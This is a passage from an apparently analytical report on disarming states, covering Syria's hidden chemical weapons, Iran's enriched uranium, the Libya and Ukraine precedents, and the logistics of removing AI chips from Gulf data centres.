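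The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, gave the same figure of 42 bombs on 24 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026) reports that she also said inspectors had found more suspicious equipment early that month and that Syria had agreed to speed up the work.

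The day before, Syrian minister Raed al-Saleh had announced the destruction of the "first chemical missile" from Assad's stockpile. Attal (2026), in *Al-Saleh*, quotes him as calling it a turning point, and Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, describes him showing delegates a piece of the weapon. All three reports come from SANA, Syria's state news agency. It is unclear whether the missile was separate from the 42 bombs. It may have been one of the rockets, which were due for destruction under the same plan.

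Some experts want the remaining weapons destroyed quickly. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) cites warnings that more weapons may be buried or accessible to thieves. In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council allowed faster destruction on site in exceptional cases. But the weapons are evidence of crimes, and Syria is preparing its first trial over chemical attacks, so inspectors must record and sample what they find before anyone destroys it.

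The search may never be complete. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect to ever have a "100-percent accurate declaration". He partly blamed the Israeli air strikes, which may have buried or scattered some of the evidence.

### Did Assad give up his arsenal or buy time?

The main argument for the operation is the amount it removed. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) puts the total at 1,308 metric tons and calls this the vast majority of the arsenal. In spring 2014 the government could not reach one storage site for weeks, and during 2014 and 2015 Islamic State and other rebels captured large parts of Syria, including military bases. When the government's army collapsed in December 2024, whoever reached the depots first could have taken whatever was in them.

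No later chemical attack in Syria killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. This is fairly weak evidence that the removal limited later attacks, because deaths also depend on the weather, the target and the amount of agent that reaches it. But a government with hundreds of tonnes of sarin precursor could have attacked on a larger scale.

The case against the operation is that Assad gained from it and kept some of his chemical weapons capability. The threatened strikes did not take place in 2013, and for the next nine months the mission depended on his government to pack and deliver the chemicals. When the last of them left, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) praised the government's "constructive cooperation and commitment". The government kept bombs, rockets and the ability to use sarin, and Assad stayed in power for another ten years.

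It is too early to say how much Assad kept. Inspectors have found dozens of munitions, compared with about 1,260 that Syria declared in 2013, but they have visited only a minority of the suspected sites. If they find large stocks of chemicals at the others, the claim that the operation removed the vast majority of Syria's stockpile will look much weaker.

On present evidence, Assad probably gave up most of his arsenal to avoid being attacked and kept a reserve because he thought he could hide it. The operation worked well for keeping chemical weapons from rebels, looters and a successor government, because that depended on how much left the country. It did much less to stop Assad from using them, since he needed only a small amount to attack a town.

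The deal also helped after Syria's government changed, because the country's duties under the Convention did not lapse. The OPCW therefore had a legal basis for returning in 2025 without negotiating a new agreement, and it had a list of unanswered questions to start from.

### Syria and the six conditions

| Condition | Declared stockpile, 2013–2014 | Hidden weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can find and count it | Yes, once Syria had declared it | Not until Assad fell, and only partly since |
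| Hard to copy or replace | Mostly | Sarin fairly hard, chlorine easy |
| A custodian who consents and has control | Yes, under threat, though one site was out of reach for weeks | No under Assad; since then consent, but incomplete control |
| Somewhere safe to go | Yes, the *Cape Ray* and plants in four countries | Partly; Syria has begun destroying empty munitions at home |
| Inspectors can check for remnants | Poorly | Better since 2025 |
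| A funded body to deal with it | Yes | Yes, through voluntary contributions |

Money has not been the main obstacle. In May 2026 the OPCW had €15.8 million for that year's work in Syria and estimated it needed another €13.5 million by the end of 2027. By September its fund covered the expected costs for 2026 and 2027, according to the American representative on the Security Council. Seven countries, including the United States, Turkey and Qatar, are helping Syria plan the destruction.

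Assad agreed mainly to avoid being bombed, whereas the leaders of Ukraine and Libya expected to gain money, trade or better relations. He had to hand over enough to satisfy Washington and Moscow, but he had little reason to reveal weapons that neither could locate. A leader who consents under threat may cooperate quickly and still hide a reserve, particularly if he is fighting for survival and might want to use it later. Inspectors did not find Syria's hidden bombs until almost a year and a half after Assad lost power.

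## What can outsiders do when the holder refuses?

Assad gave up most of his chemical weapons under threat of attack. If a holder refuses despite such threats, or if nobody is left in charge to agree, outsiders can still bomb the weapons or send troops to take them. Israel bombed Syria's weapons sites in December 2024, within days of Assad's fall. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in 2026, and the American government considered sending troops to seize Iran's enriched uranium. The bombing destroyed much equipment in both countries but made it harder to find out what was left.

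### Syria in the days after Assad

Rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a group on the American list of terrorist organisations, drove Assad from power on 8 December 2024. The next day Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, confirmed that Israel had hit chemical weapons sites. FDD (2024), a brief from a Washington research institute, quotes him as saying that Israel's only interest was the security of its citizens and that it wanted to keep such weapons from extremists.

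These strikes were part of a much larger campaign. IDF (2024), the Israeli military's account, lists more than 350 air strikes on airfields, air defences, weapons factories and other targets, and missile ship attacks on two ports where 15 Syrian naval vessels were docked. It includes Scud and cruise missiles among the weapons destroyed but does not mention chemical weapons. ACLED's *Israeli airstrikes reach an all time high after Assad regime falls* (2024) gives an estimate, apparently from the Israeli military, that the campaign destroyed 70 to 80 percent of the old government's strategic military capabilities in its first 48 hours. Such an estimate can only cover known weapons, so it reveals little about hidden ones.

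On 12 December the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, told member states that he did not yet know whether the strikes had hit any chemical weapons sites. In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024), he warned that the strikes could cause contamination and destroy evidence of past attacks, and that dangerous chemicals or equipment might go missing. He asked anyone with information about the programme to share it.

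The OPCW could not have secured the sites that week, because it had kept no permanent staff in Syria since 2022. When it wrote to Syria's diplomats on 9 December to remind the country of its obligations, they replied that they could not forward the message for the time being. OPCW teams did not start visiting sites until March 2025. The best argument for the strikes is that looters or armed groups might have reached the depots long before then. Arias had already heard encouraging signals from within Syria about getting rid of the remaining weapons, and the new government later cooperated, but Israel could not have been sure in the first two days that it would.

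Syria's ambassador to the OPCW later confirmed that the strikes had complicated the search, as Arias had feared. If inspectors find a collapsed bunker and no shells, they have to work out whether the shells burned, lie under the rubble or were trucked away beforehand. At a Security Council meeting in 2025, a UN official passed on the OPCW's view that the work ahead would probably be more complex than destroying the declared stockpile. Several council members also raised concerns about further Israeli air strikes that July, according to the United Nations.

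The campaign also missed some of the weapons, including the undeclared bombs and rockets that inspectors found in May 2026.

### Iran's 440.9 kilograms

Iran's government, unlike Assad's, has stayed in control of its country. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA estimates that when the bombing started, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. That was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

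The IAEA could give such a precise figure because its inspectors had access to Iran's declared sites at the time. Officials and journalists were still using that figure in November 2026 because no inspector had been able to check it since.

The bombing also directly prevented an inspection. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan in central Iran. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency admits that it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

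Iran is responsible for much of the delay since then, because it has refused to let inspectors return to the bombed sites. At a Security Council meeting in October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A month earlier, he had told the IAEA's board that the agency had been blind to the programme for over a year (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA's Grossi*).

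Much of the uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Arab News' *Securing Iran's enriched uranium by force would be risky and complex* (2026) reports Grossi's estimate of roughly 200 kilograms there, with more at Natanz and perhaps a smaller amount at Fordow, the two main enrichment sites. In March 2026 the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that her agencies had "high confidence" that they knew where the stockpile was. But *Trump May Seize Iran's Nuclear Stockpile*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says about half of it could be in other underground or secret facilities.

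On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Axios' *U.S. weighs sending special forces to seize Iran's nuclear stockpile* reports that early strikes on Natanz and Isfahan seemed intended to seal the entrances so that nobody could move the uranium. Sealing them is a crude way to secure the uranium in place, with rubble instead of guards and seals, and it depends on Iran not digging. CSIS points to satellite images showing that Iran had cleared old tunnel entrances near Isfahan since the 2025 strikes. But the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026) concludes from such images that Iran had probably not recovered any of its uranium and did not seem to be in a hurry to do so.

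### Sending troops to take it

In the first week of the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told members of Congress, referring to the uranium, that "people are going to have to go and get it." Officials told Axios that the government had discussed flying the uranium out or bringing in experts to dilute it on the spot. President Donald Trump said the United States would not do it then but might later.

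CSIS supports the idea if it can work, and sets out three requirements. The troops would need to know exactly where the uranium was. They would also need complete control of the air, because the cargo planes carrying it away would be slow and easy to shoot down. And the United States should agree with the IAEA beforehand on how to handle the captured uranium.

Gabbard's confidence suggests that the United States might have met the first requirement by learning which tunnel holds the uranium, but reaching it could still be difficult. Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the US Army, told Arab News that helicopters would probably have to bring in excavators to clear the entrances, and that troops might have to build an airstrip. She expected decoys and booby traps inside. The custody requirement could also be a problem. Grossi said that the IAEA was considering joining a mission if Iran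 agreed to one, but that "nothing can happen while bombs are falling."

The uranium is in a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and is compact enough to fit into 26 to about 52 canisters of up to 50 kilograms each. David Albright, a former inspector, calls the canisters "pretty robust". But if air strikes had cracked them and let in moisture, anyone entering the tunnels would need protection against toxic, corrosive fluorine. The troops would also have to keep the canisters apart, because enough highly enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction and give off a burst of radiation.

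Wormuth thinks Isfahan alone would easily take 1,000 military personnel. CSIS estimates that the whole operation would take hundreds of people, or even more than a thousand, depending on how deep the uranium is and how many sites hold it. The Polish institute thinks even a raid limited to Isfahan would need at least a battalion, or several hundred soldiers, just to protect the commandos and nuclear experts. It also recommends a full rehearsal. One of Axios's sources, by contrast, described "small special ops raids" without a big force. A small team seems unlikely to be able to dig out blocked tunnels and hold off the Iranian army at the same time.

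None of these analysts estimates how many days the operation would take. CSIS thinks the time needed is perhaps the greatest risk, and the Polish institute expects Iran to counterattack during the operation.

In Kazakhstan in 1994, 31 people took four weeks to pack 581 kilograms of uranium with the owner's help. Iran's uranium should be easier to pack because it is all in one chemical form and already in transport canisters. Nearly all the extra people needed in Iran would therefore be there to fight, dig and stand guard. Troops might need less than four weeks at Isfahan, but they would have to reach the uranium first, and they would be in hostile territory the whole time.

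The US Department of Energy drew on its experience in Kazakhstan to build a mobile packaging unit, which has since taken nuclear material out of several countries. Scott Roecker, who used to run the department's removal office, told Arab News that the unit would be ideal for the job in Iran if Tehran agreed. The unit also worked in Iraq in 2004, 2007 and 2008, but by then the United States had invaded and overthrown the hostile government that could have stood in the way.

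The Polish institute estimates that a successful raid on Isfahan would still leave Iran with enough highly enriched uranium for the cores of three or four warheads, and with more than 8 tons of low-enriched uranium. No such raid is publicly known to have taken place by late November 2026.

### The agreement to dilute it

The United States and Iran announced a ceasefire in April 2026 and negotiated for the next two months. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says only acceptable way to handle enriched uranium is dilution* (2026) reports that on 12 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the only acceptable solution was to dilute the uranium inside Iran. A few days later the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum. Xinhua's *U.S. officials release full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026) reports an electronic signing on 15 June, while ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026)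 gives the date as 17 June.

The memorandum gave the United States and Iran 60 days to reach a final deal, including what to do with the uranium. According to *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026), the minimum would be "downblending on site under the supervision of the IAEA". Downblending means mixing highly enriched uranium with less enriched material until it is suitable only for civilian use. Calling this the minimum presumably let the Americans keep asking for removal while the Iranians planned to keep the diluted uranium. In the meantime Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was. The United States promised to lift its naval blockade and to help arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction.

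Dilution under supervision would have made Iran much less able to build a bomb quickly, especially with its enrichment plants in ruins. Inspectors would also have had to measure what went into the mixture, which would have given the IAEA a new count. But Albright had said in the spring that dilution was probably not feasible inside Iran, since the war might have wrecked the necessary equipment. Darya Dolzikova of the Royal United Services Institute also thought it unlikely, because the process is long and complicated. Outsiders could perhaps have brought in equipment, but the bombing had made it harder to carry out the only solution Iran would accept.

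The plan never got that far. In late June Grossi expected his inspectors to return to Iran's enrichment sites under the memorandum, according to India TV News' *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon?* (2026). But Iran and the United States disagreed over who controlled shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas. Iran attacked commercial ships using a route outside its control, and the United States began new air strikes on 7 July. The next day Trump declared the ceasefire over, and he soon restored the blockade. Neither side had formally cancelled the memorandum by mid-July, as Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) notes, but Krauss found no public sign of progress towards a final deal.

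The agreement broke down for reasons other than the uranium. The memorandum combined the nuclear question with shipping, sanctions and the war in Lebanon, so a dispute over any of these could stop work on the uranium. The Trilateral Statement on Ukraine's warheads had been much narrower. It also had the two sides exchange warheads for fuel in stages, whereas the memorandum did not require Iran to do anything with its uranium until the final deal.

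The large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by November, but the blockade continued. On 11 November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had ruled out removing "a single atom" of Iran's enriched uranium. He said Iran had told Russia this, which outsiders had often suggested as a destination for the uranium.

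Ten days later, Araghchi sounded more flexible, but only on what might happen inside Iran. He thought a deal was feasible if the uranium stayed in the country, according to Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). He also said Iran would use the uranium as it saw fit, a weaker offer than the supervised dilution in the memorandum. The United States wanted a clear timetable and written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not start enriching again. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on 21 November that the talks had stalled over this, despite several compromise proposals from mediators.

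### What force achieved

Bombing works best against targets that are large, fixed and slow to rebuild. According to Axios, the June 2025 strikes destroyed nearly all of Iran's centrifuges, and by March 2026 there was no evidence that Iran had started enriching again. Before the strikes, Iran had been building up its highly enriched uranium since 2021, and inspectors could report this but had no power to stop it.

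It is less clear how much time the strikes gained. The Polish institute lists several estimates made after the June 2025 strikes. Trump said they had "totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could restore them in three or four months. The CIA thought Iran would need at least one to two years to build a first warhead, and some independent experts thought 8 to 12 months. These estimates have not been tested, because Iran does not seem to have tried to build a bomb since.

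The uranium was much harder to destroy than the plants. Bombs can bury a canister or break it open, but the uranium remains, and it will stay usable for far longer than any government is likely to last. Israel killed an estimated 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, which may have slowed the programme but also removed people whom inspectors might later need to interview. Inspectors in Libya relied heavily on interviews to reconstruct what had happened there.

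Force can replace only one of the six conditions, the holder's consent. The attackers still have to find the material, take it somewhere safe and have people who can handle it. Checking for remnants will probably be harder than under an agreement, because the attackers have damaged the evidence and the people who know the answers have less reason to help. Bombing a data centre would cause a similar problem, since the ruins would not show whether anyone had copied the model weights.

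Even if Iran gave the IAEA full access, the inspectors might not be able to account for all 440.9 kilograms. Suppose they recovered 380. The missing 60 kilograms would be more than enough for one bomb, and the inspectors might never find out whether the material leaked from broken canisters under Fordow or someone moved it to a warehouse before the tunnels collapsed.

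## Does the fate of those who disarmed make the next bargain harder?

Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later NATO aircraft bombed his army and rebels killed him. The last Soviet warheads left Ukraine in 1996, and Russia attacked the country in 2014 and again in 2022. Many officials and scholars conclude that a ruler who gives up a weapon loses what deterred his enemies, and that other rulers who see this will refuse to disarm.

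These examples have probably led governments to demand more in return for disarming. But Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after both Gaddafi's death and Russia's seizure of Crimea, so such bargains were still possible. A failing government may also need help against its own rebels more than anything else, and Gaddafi's deal did not include that.

### What each side had promised

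When Libyans rose against Gaddafi in 2011 and his forces cracked down, the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. President Barack Obama said that waiting one more day could have led to a massacre in Benghazi. According to the US government, the intervention did not break any specific promise to Libya.

According to the Stimson Center, Libya was frustrated by late 2004 because the security assurances and weapons it had hoped for had not arrived. *The Libya Model Disarmament* (Mahamad, 2025) cites Elliott Abrams, a former White House adviser, who wrote that Gaddafi gave up his programmes to gain international legitimacy and stay in power.

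| | American promise | What Libya seems to have expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions relief | Nothing specific | Quick relief | Most economic sanctions ended in 2004, too slowly for Gaddafi |
| Recognition | Nothing specific | Normal relations and help with nuclear power | Removal from the terrorism list in 2006 and fuller diplomatic ties, but limited nuclear help |
| Freedom from attack | None on public record | A security assurance | NATO air strikes in 2011 |
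| Help against rebels | None on public record | Unclear, though it wanted Western arms | NATO helped the rebels |

Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told Russian television that the lesson was to never trust NATO's members: "Over one night they change their mind and they start bombing."

Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum not to attack Ukraine, but broke that promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and again by launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain had not agreed to defend Ukraine, although Ukrainians who understood the memorandum's assurances as guarantees could reasonably have expected more from both countries.

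So Gaddafi relied on goodwill that nobody had put in writing, while Ukraine relied on a document with no means of enforcement.

### How North Korea and Iran use the example

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (PRI, 2011). In 2013, a week after a nuclear test, the state news agency said that the "tragic consequences" in countries that gave up nuclear programmes proved North Korea had been "very far-sighted" (TRANSCEND Media Service, *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*). In 2016 the agency said that Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes.

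Libya's example nearly prevented a summit in 2018. John Bolton, President Donald Trump's national security adviser, recommended the "Libyan model" for disarming North Korea. Vice President Mike Pence then used the phrase to mean Gaddafi's downfall, and warned that North Korea's story could end the same way if its leader, Kim Jong Un, did not make a deal. When an interviewer asked whether this was a threat, Pence replied, "I think it's more of a fact," according to the Arms Control Association's *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*.

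North Korea's vice foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, answered on 24 May. The Korea Policy Institute's *North Korea Rejects the Libya Model; U.S Cancels the June 12 Summit* (2018) reproduces her statement, which ridicules Pence for comparing a nuclear power to Libya, which had "simply installed a few items of equipment and fiddled around with them". Pence's comparison had also made Libya's fate sound like what would happen to Kim if he accepted a deal. Trump cancelled the summit on the day of Choe's statement, but he and Kim still met that June.

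Choe also said that North Korea had made great sacrifices to build up its strength "in order not to follow in Libya's footstep". But Gaddafi's fall came too late to explain why North Korea first built a bomb. As a 2011 article for the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out, North Korea had already rejected the Libyan model and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, when Gaddafi was still secure. His fall gave it a better argument for a decision it had already made. The article adds, however, that a deal to trade disarmament for diplomatic relations was still open after the test, so Gaddafi's fall may have made North Korea less willing to reconsider.

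Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said on 21 March 2011 that Gaddafi had handed over his nuclear facilities "like a child who is glad to be given a chocolate". The air strikes on Libya had just begun, and Gaddafi was still in power. *Operation Odyssey Dawn and a Nuclear Instruction Undone* (Homayounvash, 2011), which quotes the remark, takes it to mean that Iran now saw nuclear defiance as a protection for its sovereignty.

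But Khamenei's main point seems to have been about humiliation. According to the summary on his website, Leader.ir's *Ali Məqamlı Rəhbər səkkizinci imam Əli İbn Musa Rizanın (ə) müqəddəs ziyarətgahının* (2011), the handover and the Egyptian president's support for Israel had both wounded people's dignity and helped to cause the Arab uprisings. In the same summary, he condemned both Gaddafi's killing of Libyans and the Western attack. He contrasted Libya with Iran, which he said had expanded its nuclear capabilities every year despite threats. He was warning that giving in to the West could turn a ruler's own people against him, which is a different argument from the claim that a bomb would have kept NATO away.

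Iranian media made the second argument more directly in April 2025, after Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu called for a Libyan-style agreement with Iran. Mahamad reports that the news site Fararu described Libya as defenceless against NATO and its own rebels once it had shipped out its equipment. Tasnim, an agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, called the agreement "an obvious deception".

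### Would the weapons have protected them?

Libya had no nuclear bomb to deter anyone with. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials before Gaddafi fell, thinks the nuclear project was closer to a plan than a programme. Peck cites her finding that the officials saw nuclear weapons as a passive deterrent with little positive use and preferred conventional arms.

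Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*, disputes the idea that Gaddafi gave up a worthless weapons programme. Libya had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the programme, and in 2003 the country's leaders believed they were a few years from a weapon. That belief matters because a ruler bases his demands on what he thinks he is giving up.

If Gaddafi had kept the programme, he would have had about seven more years to finish a bomb before the uprising. That might have been enough for a competent programme, but Libya had got very little of its equipment to work, and its main supplier was about to be exposed. He probably gave up only a small chance of having a bomb by 2011. A bomb might well have made NATO more cautious, but it would have been of little use against rebels in Libya's own cities.

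Gaddafi had also not disarmed completely. He still had mustard agent, some of it in shells, and this did not stop NATO from intervening. Salama had concluded years earlier that Libya's modest arsenal could not adequately deter established military powers.

Ukraine gave up actual warheads, but it could not fire them, and they would probably have worn out by about 2007. It would then have needed its own nuclear industry to keep a deterrent that might have stopped Russia in 2014. Ukraine might have built one, at enormous cost and against the wishes of the United States and Russia. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up their warheads, and Russia has not invaded either, though neither had a comparable quarrel with Russia.

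Assad's history also complicates the lesson. He stayed in power for ten years after giving up most of his chemical weapons, and those he kept hidden did not stop rebels from overthrowing him in 2024.

Iran had no nuclear bomb but kept enough uranium to make several, which was part of the reason it was attacked in 2025 and 2026. An unfinished weapons programme can therefore attract an attack without being able to deter one. That risk gives rulers a reason to bargain as well as a reason to finish a weapon quickly.

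North Korea is the best case for keeping a bomb, but its survival does not show how much the warheads added to its security. *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026) cites an estimate of around 60 warheads, with material for at least 30 more. Nobody has tried to overthrow Kim by force, but nobody had invaded North Korea in the half-century before its first test either.

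### Making a deal after Libya

Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, says the deals with Ukraine, Libya and Iran all began with trust and ended in betrayal. Trump took the United States out of the 2015 Iran agreement in 2018. Castelli argues that other governments have learned from this pattern that deterrence is the only reliable insurance.

Pauly offers a less pessimistic explanation in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to the same book. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will prevent the punishment. But whatever makes a threat more frightening can also make the promise to withhold it less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that his concessions in the 1990s stopped once he concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. These recordings are better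 evidence than North Korea's press statements because Saddam was talking to his advisers.

Pauly describes several ways to make an assurance more believable. The threatening government can tie each punishment to a single demand, restrain allies who might attack anyway, and reveal what it already knows, so the target does not fear that confessing will bring new punishment. In Libya, separate sanctions for Lockerbie and for the weapons let Gaddafi settle one dispute at a time. Even so, when he saw Saddam's capture on television in December 2003, he hesitated to go through with disarmament until he had spoken to the other side by telephone again.

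Iran's 2015 agreement is Pauly's main evidence that a bad precedent can be overcome. The Obama administration separated the nuclear question from Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and Israel decided at the time against attacking on its own. Homayounvash had expected the war in Libya to push Iran closer to a nuclear deterrent, but four years later Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Unlike Gaddafi, though, it kept part of the programme, perhaps partly because of what happened in Libya.

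Iran now has more direct reasons for distrust than Libya's fate. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement and then bombed Iran twice. In June 2026 American officials tied reconstruction money and the release of frozen funds to benchmarks, and Trump soon said the United States would not "invest" money in Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Naharnet's *Iran tells Pakistani mediator it rejects moving enriched uranium out of country* (2026) quotes Rezaei, Iran's security chief, as ruling out negotiations "until America takes steps to build trust".

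The attacks on Iran may have hardened North Korea's existing position too. In a March 2026 speech, Kim rejected trading disarmament for economic benefits or security guarantees, StratNews Global reported. According to Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026), some experts think the attacks led him to demand more in return for resuming talks. Yang Moo-jin, a South Korean specialist, told DW that events had reinforced Pyongyang's "long-standing argument". Kim still left room for talks if Washington stopped demanding disarmament as a precondition.

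Pauly's methods would be harder to use with a failing government. A ruler who is losing to rebels is often shelling towns or shooting protesters, which may give outsiders a new reason to intervene after the weapons are gone. Washington could promise not to attack Gaddafi over his centrifuges, but it could not credibly have promised to stand aside whatever he did to Benghazi, and most people would not have wanted it to.

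### What would a failing government want for its AI?

No government is known to have bargained away its AI systems, so any answer is inference from the weapons cases.

A nuclear weapon serves mostly as a deterrent, but a government can use AI every day. Suppose a government that has lost half its territory uses AI to pick out phones that may belong to insurgents, assign targets to drones and plan fuel deliveries to hospitals. Its checkpoints would work as before if it gave up a warhead, but without these AI systems the police would have too few people to read hundreds of thousands of call records, and hospitals might run short of fuel. Its ruler might therefore value AI less than a bomb for deterring an invasion, but more for keeping the government running in the short term.

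Assad's case provides some support for this. He was using chemical weapons in his war, and he gave up most of them but kept enough to go on attacking towns. A government might similarly surrender a large data centre while hiding the smaller system that its drone units depend on.

It would probably ask for quick payment and a promise that nobody would attack once its drones were less effective, and it might insist that the rebels give up their AI as well. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, made a similar demand in 2024, when he said Iran would put aside its weapons if Israel did the same. Outsiders who support the rebels might be able to get them to agree, but other outsiders would be promising something they do not control.

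The price could also be low. If the government can download a similar model the next day, it loses little by deleting the one it has, and outsiders gain little by paying for the deletion. They would also have trouble knowing whether the government had kept a copy. Pauly describes a similar problem with the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom. Only about 300 victims had paid after a week, and many victims doubted they would get their files back. Foreign governments might be just as reluctant to pay for a deletion they could not confirm.

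Outsiders could replace some of the daily benefits instead of making a single payment for them. Ukraine received reactor fuel in return for its warheads, and a foreign company could plan the hospital deliveries as long as the government kept to the deal. The government would then depend on foreigners who might cut it off at the worst moment, the kind of overnight change Saif al-Islam complained about. Few democracies would agree to replace the system that tracks insurgents' phones, because the police could also use it against peaceful opponents. The government would have to go without phone tracking or be compensated in some other way, and it would have a strong reason to cheat.

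## Could AI chips and data centres be removed, locked or destroyed?

Outsiders could probably fly 10,000 AI chips out of a country on four military transport aircraft, if the people running the data centre helped them. Chips scattered across army bases would be much harder to find. A lock that shuts chips down from abroad is still only a proposal. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 disrupted banking and payments for ordinary people.

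### Where the exposed chips are

No country in the middle of a civil war appears to have a large AI data centre. The nearest case is the Gulf, where Iran has attacked several states with stable governments. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle among the companies that own, run or rent data centres there, or work with local partners. Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a smaller but growing presence.

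The largest project is in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, where work on the first gigawatt started in May 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an Emirati company, leads the project's consortium, which includes American partners.

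Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, needs US government permission for many of its foreign sales. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

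In July 2026 the United States dropped the licence requirement for many buyers in the UAE. The table follows the text of the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Buyer in the UAE | Needs a US licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
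| Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No |
| All other companies, including state-owned ones not on the approved list | Yes |

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by that date or apply again. American rules against certain uses and users still cover everyone in the table.

The rule took effect about four months after the drone strikes. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connects the rule with the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, think it is unclear what the United States got in return. It gave up an opportunity to set conditions for an emergency. A licence could require, for example, an evacuation plan or a right to inspect the chips after a change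 of government.

The 2027 expiry date might sound like a lock, but it only affects new deliveries. Any chips that G42 already has would keep working.

In a crisis, much would depend on who ran the data centre. Amazon could shut down its own racks in the Gulf and ask for their return, but whoever controlled the roads would have to let the trucks through. If the Emirati armed forces had bought the chips and installed them on a base, there might be no American company on site to shut them down or send them back.

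### Flying out 10,000 chips

Blackwell chips often come in a liquid-cooled rack called the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 chips and weighs about 1.36 tonnes. Ten thousand chips would fill 139 racks, weighing about 190 tonnes in total. A C-17, the type of aircraft that flew nuclear equipment out of Libya, can carry about 77 tonnes but has room for only 18 standard pallets. With two crated racks to a pallet, it could take 36 racks, so moving all 139 would take four flights.

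The packing time is harder to estimate because nobody is known to have evacuated an AI data centre. Suppose a crew needs four hours to shut down a rack, drain the coolant, disconnect the cables and crate it. Ten crews working 12-hour days could then pack 30 racks a day and finish in five days. Including transport by truck and plane, the operation might take a week.

The team that removed uranium from Kazakhstan needed four weeks, but its cargo was toxic and came in many forms. The server racks are all alike and are safe to touch once the power is off.

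The estimate assumes that staff cooperate, the airport is open and the roads are safe. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Moving the 139 racks would take only about 14 truckloads, compared with the 55 for which Libya had to close roads, but one militia checkpoint could still block the whole shipment.

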